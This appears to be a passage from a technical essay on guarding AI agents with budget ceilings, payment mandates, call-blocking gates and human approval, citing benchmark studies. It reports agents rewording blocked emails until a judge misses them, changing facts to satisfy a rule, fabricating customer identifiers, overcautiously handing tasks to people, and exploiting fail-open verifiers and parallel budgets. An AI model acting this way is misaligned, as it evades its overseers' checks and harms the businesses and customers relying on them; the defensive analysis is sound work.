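| Ceiling | What it limits |
|---|---|
| *δ*max | How many times agents may pass the task on |
| *β*max | The total blast radius of the actions |
| *ρ*max | Irreversible effects, such as payments |
| *σ*max | The sensitivity of the data |
| *κ* | Combinations of actions across different domains |
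| costmax | Computing cost |

None of these limits can increase as the task passes down the chain, and the limit on blast radius falls by 30% at each step by default.

Someone scores each resource's blast radius from 0 to 1 when the system is set up. By default, the score is weighted 40% on how many people or systems an action affects, 40% on how hard the action is to reverse and 20% on how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and an email to an outsider scores 0.78. These scores are judgements, and adding them up assumes that two emails do twice the damage of one.

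The resources that agent *pᵢ* can still affect are those within its permissions whose score fits into what is left of its budget:

*BR*(*pᵢ*) = *R*(*S*(*pᵢ*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*max(*pᵢ*) − *β*used(*pᵢ*)}

Muruaga's theorem is that this set never grows along a chain:

*BR*(*pᵢ*) ⊆ *BR*(*pᵢ*₋₁)

In the proof, the second agent's permissions are a subset of the first agent's. Its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits the amount the first agent has already used, so it cannot have more left. It can therefore affect only resources that the first agent could affect.

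Suppose the refund agent has a ceiling of 2.0 and has used 0.5. The agent it delegates to gets a ceiling of 1.4, and the 0.5 already used counts against it, which leaves 0.9. After one email to an outsider, the second agent has 0.12 left, which is too little even for a calendar entry.

The inherited amount must stay up to date. If the first agent uses another 1.2 and the second agent's record still shows 0.5, the first has 0.3 left and the second has 0.9. The second agent could then send an email that the first no longer has enough budget to send, and the theorem's conclusion would be false.

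### Sub-agents that spend in parallel

The theorem compares each agent only with the one that delegated to it, so it does not limit what several sub-agents do together. Suppose a refund agent has a ceiling of 2.0, has used none of it, and starts five sub-agents at once. Each gets a ceiling of 1.4 and inherits a used amount of zero. If each sends one email to an outsider, together they use 5 × 0.78 = 3.9, almost twice the original ceiling, even though each of the five chains satisfies the theorem.

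With money the effect is easier to appreciate. Ten sub-agents that each receive 70% of a $500 budget could spend $3,500.

A single counter for the whole session would prevent this. Muruaga's design may use one, but the theorem doesn't require it. His 99 delegation tests covered chains of two to eight steps. He states that the gate must process requests from parallel sub-agents one at a time when applying his rules on prohibited combinations, and it needs to do the same for budgets.

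One solution is to divide the budget so that the sub-agents' shares add up to no more than the parent has left. This is simple and works even when the sub-agents run on separate machines, but one sub-agent may run out of budget while another has some left.

The alternative is to charge every action to the agent that takes it and to all the agents above it. *Agent libOS* does this for model calls, tool calls, processor time and other resources. An action of cost *x* may go ahead only if, for the acting agent and for every agent *q* above it:

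spent(*q*) + reserved(*q*) + *x* ≤ *B*(*q*)

No group of sub-agents can then exceed the budget of the agent that started them, because that agent's counter includes everything they use. In the example, the first two emails bring the refund agent's count to 1.56. The third would bring it to 2.34, so the gate blocks it, even though the sub-agent that proposed it has used none of its own budget. The gate must reserve the amount at every level in one atomic step, or the race between the two $80 refunds can happen again.

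### Spending mandates

So far the company that runs the agent has set the budget. When a customer sends their own agent to buy something, the seller has no access to that budget and needs other proof that the customer agreed to the purchase. The documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) points out that payment systems normally assume a person has pressed "buy" on a trusted website.

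AP2 replaces that click with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. At launch, PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* described separate mandates for the customer's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. Version 0.2, which Eco dates to April 2026, has one mandate for the checkout and one for the payment.

Suppose Ana wants her agent to buy running shoes for at most $100 while she is asleep. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works as follows:

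1. An interface that uses no language model shows Ana the conditions, and she approves them. The result is a pair of signed "open" mandates, which also contain the agent's public key (used to check its signatures) and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent finds a pair for $90, and the seller signs a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this exact purchase. A hash ties them to the seller's record.
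4. The company that holds Ana's payment details checks the closed payment mandate against her conditions and issues a payment credential.
5. The seller checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this purchase.
6. Ana's agent receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence if there is a dispute.

All the checks must run in deterministic code, even if the seller or the payment company uses AI elsewhere. If someone persuades the agent to buy a $300 pair, the closed mandate will not match Ana's conditions, so the payment company must refuse it.

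The $100 condition is a per-action cap, so the protocol must also stop the agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. Under AP2, the agent may present an open mandate again only after it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. A payment with an unknown outcome therefore counts as spent, as it does in the reservation algorithm. The specification does not cover mandates that one shopping agent passes to another.

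This restriction applies to the shopping agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could ignore it and send Ana's mandate to ten sellers at once, for purchases of up to $1,000 in total. To make $100 a hard limit on her total spending, the company that holds her payment details has to record each use of the mandate and reserve the money before it issues a credential.

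## What agents do after a block, and what enforcement costs

When the gate blocks a $120 refund on Ana's $80 order, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result and keeps running. It may then request an $80 refund, tell Ana that it can't help, send the same call again, or look for another way to pay her the extra $40.

A refusal sometimes helps an agent correct its mistake. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that tried to change a booking before checking the customer's identity. The refusal named the missing check, so the agent asked for a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, then finished the task. Other agents get stuck. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports an airline task in which the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

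An agent can also change the facts that a rule depends on. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. No gate was running, but one that checked only the current class would have allowed the cancellation. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could edit the price on an order before refunding it.

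### Why results without a gate do not carry over

Ray proves that a developer can get the wrong answer by recording an agent working without a gate, having a judge score every action, and counting how many permitted actions a gate would have blocked. This can happen even with unlimited recordings.

The proof compares two agents that each propose two actions. For both, the first action is forbidden with probability *q*. The judge gives every action the same score, so the gate can't use scores to identify forbidden actions. If the gate allows the first action, the second is never forbidden. Recordings made without a gate therefore look identical for the two agents.

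They differ only after a block. Agent A's second action is then always permitted, while agent B's is forbidden with probability *p*. If the shop wants no forbidden actions at all, the gate must block the first action of both agents. It can then allow A's second action, but it must block B's. The expected number of permitted actions blocked is:

agent A: 1 − *q*

agent B: (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)

With *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.3, the gate wrongly blocks 0.8 actions per run for A and 1.5 for B, a difference that no analysis of the original recordings could reveal.

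The agent's reaction also affects when a gate with a fallible judge should block. Let *p* now be the probability that the proposed action is forbidden, *λ* the cost of letting a forbidden action through, and *w* the cost of blocking a permitted one. If a block had no later effects, the gate should block whenever *λp* ≥ *w*(1 − *p*). Ray adds a term Γ, the expected later cost after a block minus the expected later cost after allowing the action. The gate should block only if:

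*λp* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

Suppose leaking personal data costs the shop $100, blocking a harmless email costs $5, and an email has a 10% chance of containing personal data. The left side is 10 − 4.50 = $5.50, so the gate should block if blocking has no later costs. But if the agent tends to reword blocked emails until the judge misses the problem, a block might add $8 in expected later costs. Blocking and continuing is then worse than allowing the email. The shop could avoid both the leak and the later costs by blocking the email and ending the session.

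A gate makes better decisions if it takes into account what it has already blocked. Ray works through a small model in which the judge gives all second attempts the same score. The second attempt is forbidden 60% of the time after a block on a suspicious first action, but only 2% of the time after a block on an innocent-looking one. If the shop tolerates a forbidden action in 5% of episodes, a gate that takes the first attempt into account can limit wrong blocks to 0.55 per episode, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for a gate with one fixed threshold.

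### The same tasks with and without a gate

Ray also measured these effects on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, with an agent built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small open model. The agent ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. Each gate had another language model score every proposed call, and dropped those that scored at or above a threshold.

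| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lenient gate | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict gate | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but it blocked nearly four in five calls. The lenient gate's effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

More than half of the episodes were office tasks, where the strict gate had no security benefit because no attack succeeded even without a gate. It stopped 85% of calls in these tasks and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the banking tasks, it stopped 91% of calls, but the share completed fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of calls stopped is therefore a poor predictor of the drop in completed tasks.

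In a separate rerun, Ray compared results for 389 task-attack pairs with the gate on and off. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so new successes offset most of the attacks prevented. Ray attributes these new successes to blocks changing the agent's later path, after which a different attack succeeds.

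Some of these cases may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Without a gate, the same 389 pairs produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the rerun, so the five attacks that succeeded only with the strict gate are weaker evidence of this effect than Ray suggests. The gate's overall benefit is still too large to be chance. Ray recommends that anyone testing a gate run the same tasks with it on and off, and state whether the agent learns of each block. Repeating each condition several times would also show how much the results vary by chance.

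### Why some studies find a cost and others a gain

Other studies reach different conclusions about completed work. Most use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench. In both, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and the benchmark grades the final state of the company's database. Toolathlon's tasks are longer, and He and colleagues used 43 that involve files, documents and terminal commands. The table counts every task the benchmark marked complete, even if the agent broke a rule.

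| Study | Tasks | Agent's model | Check | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | τ-bench airline | GLM-4-9B | The same model as verifier | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| Sah and colleagues | τ-bench retail | GPT-OSS-20B | The same model as verifier | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues | τ²-bench airline | gpt-4o-mini | Four fixed rules | 29.6% | 42.0% |
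| Reddy and colleagues | τ²-bench airline | gpt-5.2 | Four fixed rules | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| He and colleagues | τ²-bench retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed rules and a verified plan | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| He and colleagues | Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed rules and a verified plan | 30.2% | 18.6% |

A block can rescue a task that a forbidden action would have ruined, or it can ruin a task that would have succeeded. The change in the share of tasks completed is roughly:

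*f* × *r* − *s* × *l*

Here *f* is the share of tasks that fail without a gate because of a forbidden action, and *r* is the fraction of those that the agent completes after the gate blocks the action. *s* is the share of tasks that succeed without a gate but have an action blocked when there is one, and *l* is the fraction of those that the agent then fails. Suppose forbidden refunds ruin 20 of the shop's 100 tasks without a gate, and the agent completes half of those after a block. The gate also blocks actions in 15 tasks that would have succeeded, and the agent fails 4 of them. The shop completes 10 − 4 = 6 more tasks with the gate than without it.

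#### Whether a forbidden action ruins the task

In the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task fails, but the agent gets no error message. Silent failures like this made up 78% of the failures observed with gpt-4o-mini. Here *f* is large, and a gate could rescue many tasks.

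The gain appeared mainly in the 26 tasks where at least one rule blocked a call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The overall gain was 12.4 percentage points, and a repeat of the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave 12.3. The agent also became more consistent, as its chance of completing a task in five out of five trials rose from 8% to 26%.

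In the retail version, the tools already reject many forbidden requests, so adding a gate can help only a little. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gate, though the difference could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to an error in one of their rules, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

These results come from one set of 50 airline tasks, and the researchers did not test their rules on new tasks. The gpt-5.2 result used five trials per task and has not been replicated. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they often provoke violations, so results from a selected set can greatly overstate the benefit.

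Sah and colleagues studied agents that often completed a task while breaking a rule. In one retail task, a customer did not want to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The test system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Blocking that lookup would have removed a success from the benchmark's count. Sah and colleagues therefore also count safe successes, which were below 6% in every configuration, with or without a verifier.

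Dantas and colleagues cite this study for blocking 94% of unsafe actions, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the other results. With the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of retail tasks, but nearly all of those completions (20.9% of all retail tasks) still involved a violation. The verifier failed open, accepting the agent's last proposal after three refusals, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 episodes. It must have approved most of the remaining violations, and the 94% presumably covers only the kinds it could recognise. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result, but they did not test one.

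#### How often the gate blocks the wrong call

Badly written fixed rules can be as inaccurate as a language model. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's correct solution. Their cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but only 2 of their baggage rule's 42 blocks were correct.

The paper credits almost all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation rule. But removing that rule from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6. The cancellation rule is clearly accurate, but this test doesn't show that it produced the whole gain.

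A correct rule can also block useful work if it is broad, like the ban on emailing outsiders after an order lookup. Muruaga reports that his design's checks, including the rules on prohibited combinations, lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

#### How well the agent recovers

GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate after a block was about 21% on airline tasks with the stricter verifier. Sah and colleagues describe this as poor, but the agent completed only 23.3% of all its airline tasks. Across both verifier designs, episodes with a refusal and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither a refusal nor an error. Refusals may also be more common in harder tasks, so the blocks themselves may have reduced success by even less than this difference. Success fell to 7.7% when an episode contained both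 a refusal and a tool error. The agents probably failed mainly because they were weak, though blocks may have made other problems worse.

Most of the agents in these studies used small or older models. Agents with stronger models may recover from a block more often, but they may also find more ways around it.

#### What a plan adds

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, has a language model write a plan in a small formal language before the agent acts. A program then checks every path through the plan against the rules. If it finds an error, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes, the agent uses the best partly verified one. A gate still checks each call while the agent works, because the agent may depart from the plan.

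The large gain in the retail tasks came mostly from planning. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 committed only 17 violations in 114 tasks, too few for blocking to explain a rise of 37 points. It usually failed by being too cautious. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it transferred the customer to a person in 23 tasks. The plan specified which change to make and when.

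On Toolathlon, completed tasks fell from 30.2% to 18.6% with Soteria, but tasks completed without a violation rose from 11.6% to 18.6%. Soteria recorded no violations on any benchmark, which is less impressive because its gate enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new ones.

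Simple blocking did nearly as well in another test. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 35.2% without a violation when it had no gate, 48.0% with AgentSpec's rules, and 50.8% with Soteria, which was limited to three planning retries. The confidence intervals for AgentSpec and Soteria overlap. He and colleagues did not test their gate without a plan, so their results don't show how much the plan helped after a block.

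### What the agent should receive after a block

The gate's designers can choose what the agent gets in place of the result it wanted. After a blocked $120 refund, the options include:

| Response | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Blocked" | The agent has to guess what was wrong |
| Refusal with a reason | "The refund exceeds the price paid" | The reason also helps an attacker map the limits |
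| Suggested alternative | "You may refund up to $80" | A safe alternative may not exist |
| Verified plan | The remaining steps for this refund | Planning costs time and money |
| Return to a person | Nothing until someone responds | The customer waits |

None of these studies compared all five on the same tasks. Reddy and colleagues returned a reason with each refusal and acknowledge that the reasons may account for some of the improvement, but they did not test refusals without them. Giving a reason is a sensible default for the shop, because most of its rules are not secret and an honest agent can usually correct the amount. Rule 6 is an exception, because a detailed explanation of why the judge flagged an email would help a hijacked agent reword it.

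Giving a reason for a refusal doesn't help every agent. When agents in Sah and colleagues' study were refused three times in a row, they received the same reason each time and failed to act on it. Fewer than 5% of refusals were immediately followed by another, so allowing five or ten attempts would have made little difference.

The gate can also substitute the $80 refund itself. Suppose it wrongly intervenes in a share *α* of permitted actions, and a substitution does at most a fraction *ℓ* of the harm that a block does. Ray shows that substituting instead of blocking reduces the expected harm from these errors from *α* to at most *ℓα*, counting the harm of a wrongful block as 1. With *α* at 5% and *ℓ* at 0.2, the expected harm falls from 5% to at most 1%. The gate must report the change to the agent, which may otherwise tell Ana that she will receive $120.

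A plan suits work with a known procedure, such as a return or a cancellation. It can also include steps that a gate cannot force. Some Toolathlon rules require an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks before execution that every successful path through the plan includes this step, but the agent can still abandon the plan.

Repeated blocks suggest that the agent is stuck or hostile, or that a rule is wrong. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent continue after a single block but returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The limit of three stops a simple loop quickly, while the limit of twenty catches an agent that makes harmless calls between blocked ones. If a gate wrongly blocked 5% of permitted calls, an agent making only permitted calls would reach twenty blocks after about 400 calls, so long sessions need an accurate gate or a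 different limit.

Two of the test systems instead fail open, allowing the action. Sah and colleagues' verifier does this after three refusals, and Reddy and colleagues' gates do it if their own code crashes. Both choices keep an experiment running, but in the shop the first would let an agent get a forbidden refund by repeating the request.

### Computing time, retries and waiting

Checking a fixed rule takes almost no time. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, so 99 in 100 decisions took no longer than that, although the machine was otherwise idle. The delay that a customer notices comes from what happens around the check:

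added delay = *n* × *d* + *k* × *t* + *W*

Enforcement adds *nd* + *kt* + *W* to the time a task takes, where *n* is the number of calls, *d* the decision time per call, *k* the number of extra model turns after blocks, *t* the time per extra turn, and *W* the time spent waiting for people. Suppose Ana's request takes 20 calls, two retries of one second each, and a ten-minute wait for approval. The decisions together add about 5 milliseconds, the retries 2 seconds, and the wait 600 seconds. Fewer false blocks and approval requests would save noticeable time, but a faster rule engine would not.

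Checks that use a language model are slower and more expensive. In Sah and colleagues' tests, the agents with verifiers made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain agent and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Both designs also added a planning step, so verification accounts for only part of the increase. Token use rose most in long episodes. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the median rose from about 43,000 tokens to about 82,000, while the 95th percentile rose from 129,000 to more than 330,000. Reddy and colleagues' fixed rules required no model calls of their own.

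Soteria's planning took a median of 0.53 seconds per conversation turn with GPT-5.4-mini, but 7.95 seconds at the 99th percentile. It makes a new plan at every turn, which is expensive in a long conversation. With Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the model fees for an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, it cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

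Dividing these fees by the share of tasks completed without a violation gives a fairer comparison:

| Tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Without a guardrail | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Toolathlon | $8.38 | $2.32 |

These figures exclude the few hours He and colleagues spent writing and checking the rules for each benchmark, and the cost of repairing damage from violations. An airline that loses $200 on each forbidden cancellation would recover the extra 30 cents many times over.

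Blocking can also save time during a task. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues measured a median of about one second per step with the gate and 2.5 seconds without it. They attribute the difference to early blocks, which kept the agent from starting sequences of calls it would have had to repair later.

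## Human approval and approval fatigue

Under rule 4, a refund above $500 needs a person's approval. The reviewer can consider evidence that no fixed rule covers, such as a customer's photos of a broken armchair, but the approval step protects the shop only if the reviewer examines the request. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers do so comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. It shows that people often approve harmful requests. One cause is approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests repeat.

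### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose Farid paid $620 for an armchair and tells the agent that it arrived broken. The agent proposes a full refund. The gate stores the call, sends a request to an employee and waits. If the employee approves, the gate checks the rules again against current records and releases the refund. If the employee refuses or misses the deadline, the gate blocks it. A useful request might look like this:

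```
Refund:         $620.00 to the card that paid for the order
Order:          A-1090, armchair, paid $620.00, refunded $0.00
Why it waits:   rule 4, refund above $500
Today's total:  $900.00 now, $1,520.00 after this refund
Reversible:     no
Evidence:       2 photos from the customer
Valid until:    10:15, for this refund only
Agent's note (unverified): "Chair arrived with a broken leg."
```

The shop's software uses its own records to fill in every line except the last. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the software company Basware argues that reviewers also need enough time to look and the freedom to say no.

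According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual approval prompt in production systems is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

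The "unverified" label on the agent's note matters because the employee, who can release $620 when the agent cannot, can become another confused deputy. If the agent writes the whole request, a hijacked agent can describe a harmless refund and get approval for a different one. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted text borrowing the user's authority, and an employee who trusts a false description provides that authority.

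*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how much the source of an action's description affects approval. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the hijacked agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when the agent described it but refused when trusted software listed the recipients.

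With the trusted description, the models caught 98% of all the attacks in this test, up from 30% without it. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test people, so the experiment doesn't show how often an employee would notice the extra recipient.

Asking for approval in the agent's own chat is weaker still, because anyone who can write there can answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the system.

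### The cost of reading every request

If an agent sends 100 requests an hour and each takes 20 seconds to review, the reviewer spends:

100 × 20 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

Approvals take up more than half the hour, and the interruptions make the rest of it harder to use. Reviewers can get this time back by reading less. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. At 2 seconds each, 100 approvals take just over three minutes, but nobody can check a complicated command that quickly.

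### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of how often people catch a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

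Only 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

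If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 110 would still have gone through, only six fewer than with the classifier alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had caught 17% throughout, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved it. Most of the misses must have other causes, such as habits from earlier work, commands that testers did not understand, or indifference to an environment that was not theirs.

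The decline itself is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to the product, so they need independent confirmation. The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work because they were not protecting their own code, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people are consistently good reviewers. The sample is large enough that chance is not a serious concern, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%.

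The comparison doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, because Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this test. A gate that blocked every action would have scored 100%. Willison points out that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the harmful actions.

### Results from outside Anthropic

Two independent data sets also show people approving harmful requests, though neither repeats Anthropic's experiment.

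scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading a file of passwords.

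Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in another file. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's suspicious contents just above the prompt.

Many players were also too strict. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears old build files. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

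*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed every action allowed 40% of these overreaching actions. They each took about 142 seconds in total, or 8 seconds per action.

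| Test | Reviewers | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a public game | About 34% | 66.3% |

Some of the approvals in Yan's study were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants allowed 32% of the unrequested actions.

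Reviewers caught more where harmful requests were common. They may look harder when they expect trouble. If so, they would catch less in real work, where harmful requests are rare. But the three tests also used different people, tasks and stakes, so the comparison can't establish that expecting trouble made the difference.

### What users do with real prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. When Claude presents a plan, they reject 39%. Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts:

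| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who have written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |

An allow-rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule.

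*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

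Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They do not claim that awareness causes carelessness, and the survey relied on developers' own reports of their behavior.

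Users who approve automatically may still supervise in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works for a long coding task, but it is too late once a refund has gone out.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped reading. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless requests that were unnecessary or badly timed, and so approves 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 300 harmless requests and approves all 10 harmful ones has the same approval rate.

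More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *b* the false-block rate and *m* the miss rate:

approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*) + *hm*

If *h* is 0.1%, raising the miss rate from 0 to 100% raises the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that an approval rate as high as 97% suggests reflexive clicking. The commands Anthropic planted are much better evidence, because it knew which request was harmful.

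The 39% rejection rate for plans is ambiguous too. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach. A request to list the files in a folder gives them much less to disagree with.

### Alarms and security warnings

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that as many as 85–99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant. On average, a nurse on duty responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient.

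*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive care nurses initially handled 38.9% of alarms effectively, meaning that they checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They silenced, ignored or switched off the others without investigating, or responded late. After the hospital units introduced a manual on managing alarms, the effective share rose to 46.9%, still less than half. Fatigue may not be the only reason for the poor responses, because nurses also have competing work.

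*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. The share who heeded the warnings fell substantially over time, but much more slowly when the warnings kept changing their appearance. At the end, nearly 80% of the people who saw changing warnings still behaved safely, according to Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*.

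*The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, suggests that people who get used to ordinary notifications may also respond less to security warnings. If so, a shop should not use the same pop-up for "report ready" and "approve $620".

Approval prompts put more pressure on people than these warnings do. A nurse can ignore an alarm and carry on working, but an agent waiting for approval does nothing until someone answers, and approving is the quickest way to get it working again.

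### Asking less often

The most direct remedy is to sort actions into risk tiers, so that low-risk actions run automatically, riskier ones need approval and the riskiest are never allowed. Suppose that on a busy day the shop receives 300 refund requests, mostly for a few dollars, and another 12 for more than $500 each. Reviewing all 312 for 20 seconds each would take 104 minutes, while reviewing only the 12 large ones for two minutes each would take 24.

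A hijacked agent could keep its refunds small enough to avoid approval. Four refunds of exactly $500 on separate orders would use up the $2,000 daily budget without any employee seeing a request. The limits on automatic actions therefore have to be tight enough that the shop can accept the loss.

Podala Narasimha recommends setting tiers by the risk of the action and the environment it runs in, and sending changes through a system that keeps a history and can reverse them. He reports no measurements. Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is reasonable if review requests are rare enough for people to read them.

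In Yan's study, another 35 participants wrote their own rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the participants who used them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who reviewed every action.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. All the private-information actions in the test were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Including the time spent writing rules, participants saved about 13 seconds on average, though this could be due to chance.

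Yan recruited some of these participants later, without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result. An 18-action test is too short to show how much reducing the number of prompts would reduce fatigue over a working week. Still, the result suggests that "ask" is a weak setting for actions the shop would almost never want.

### Plans and previews

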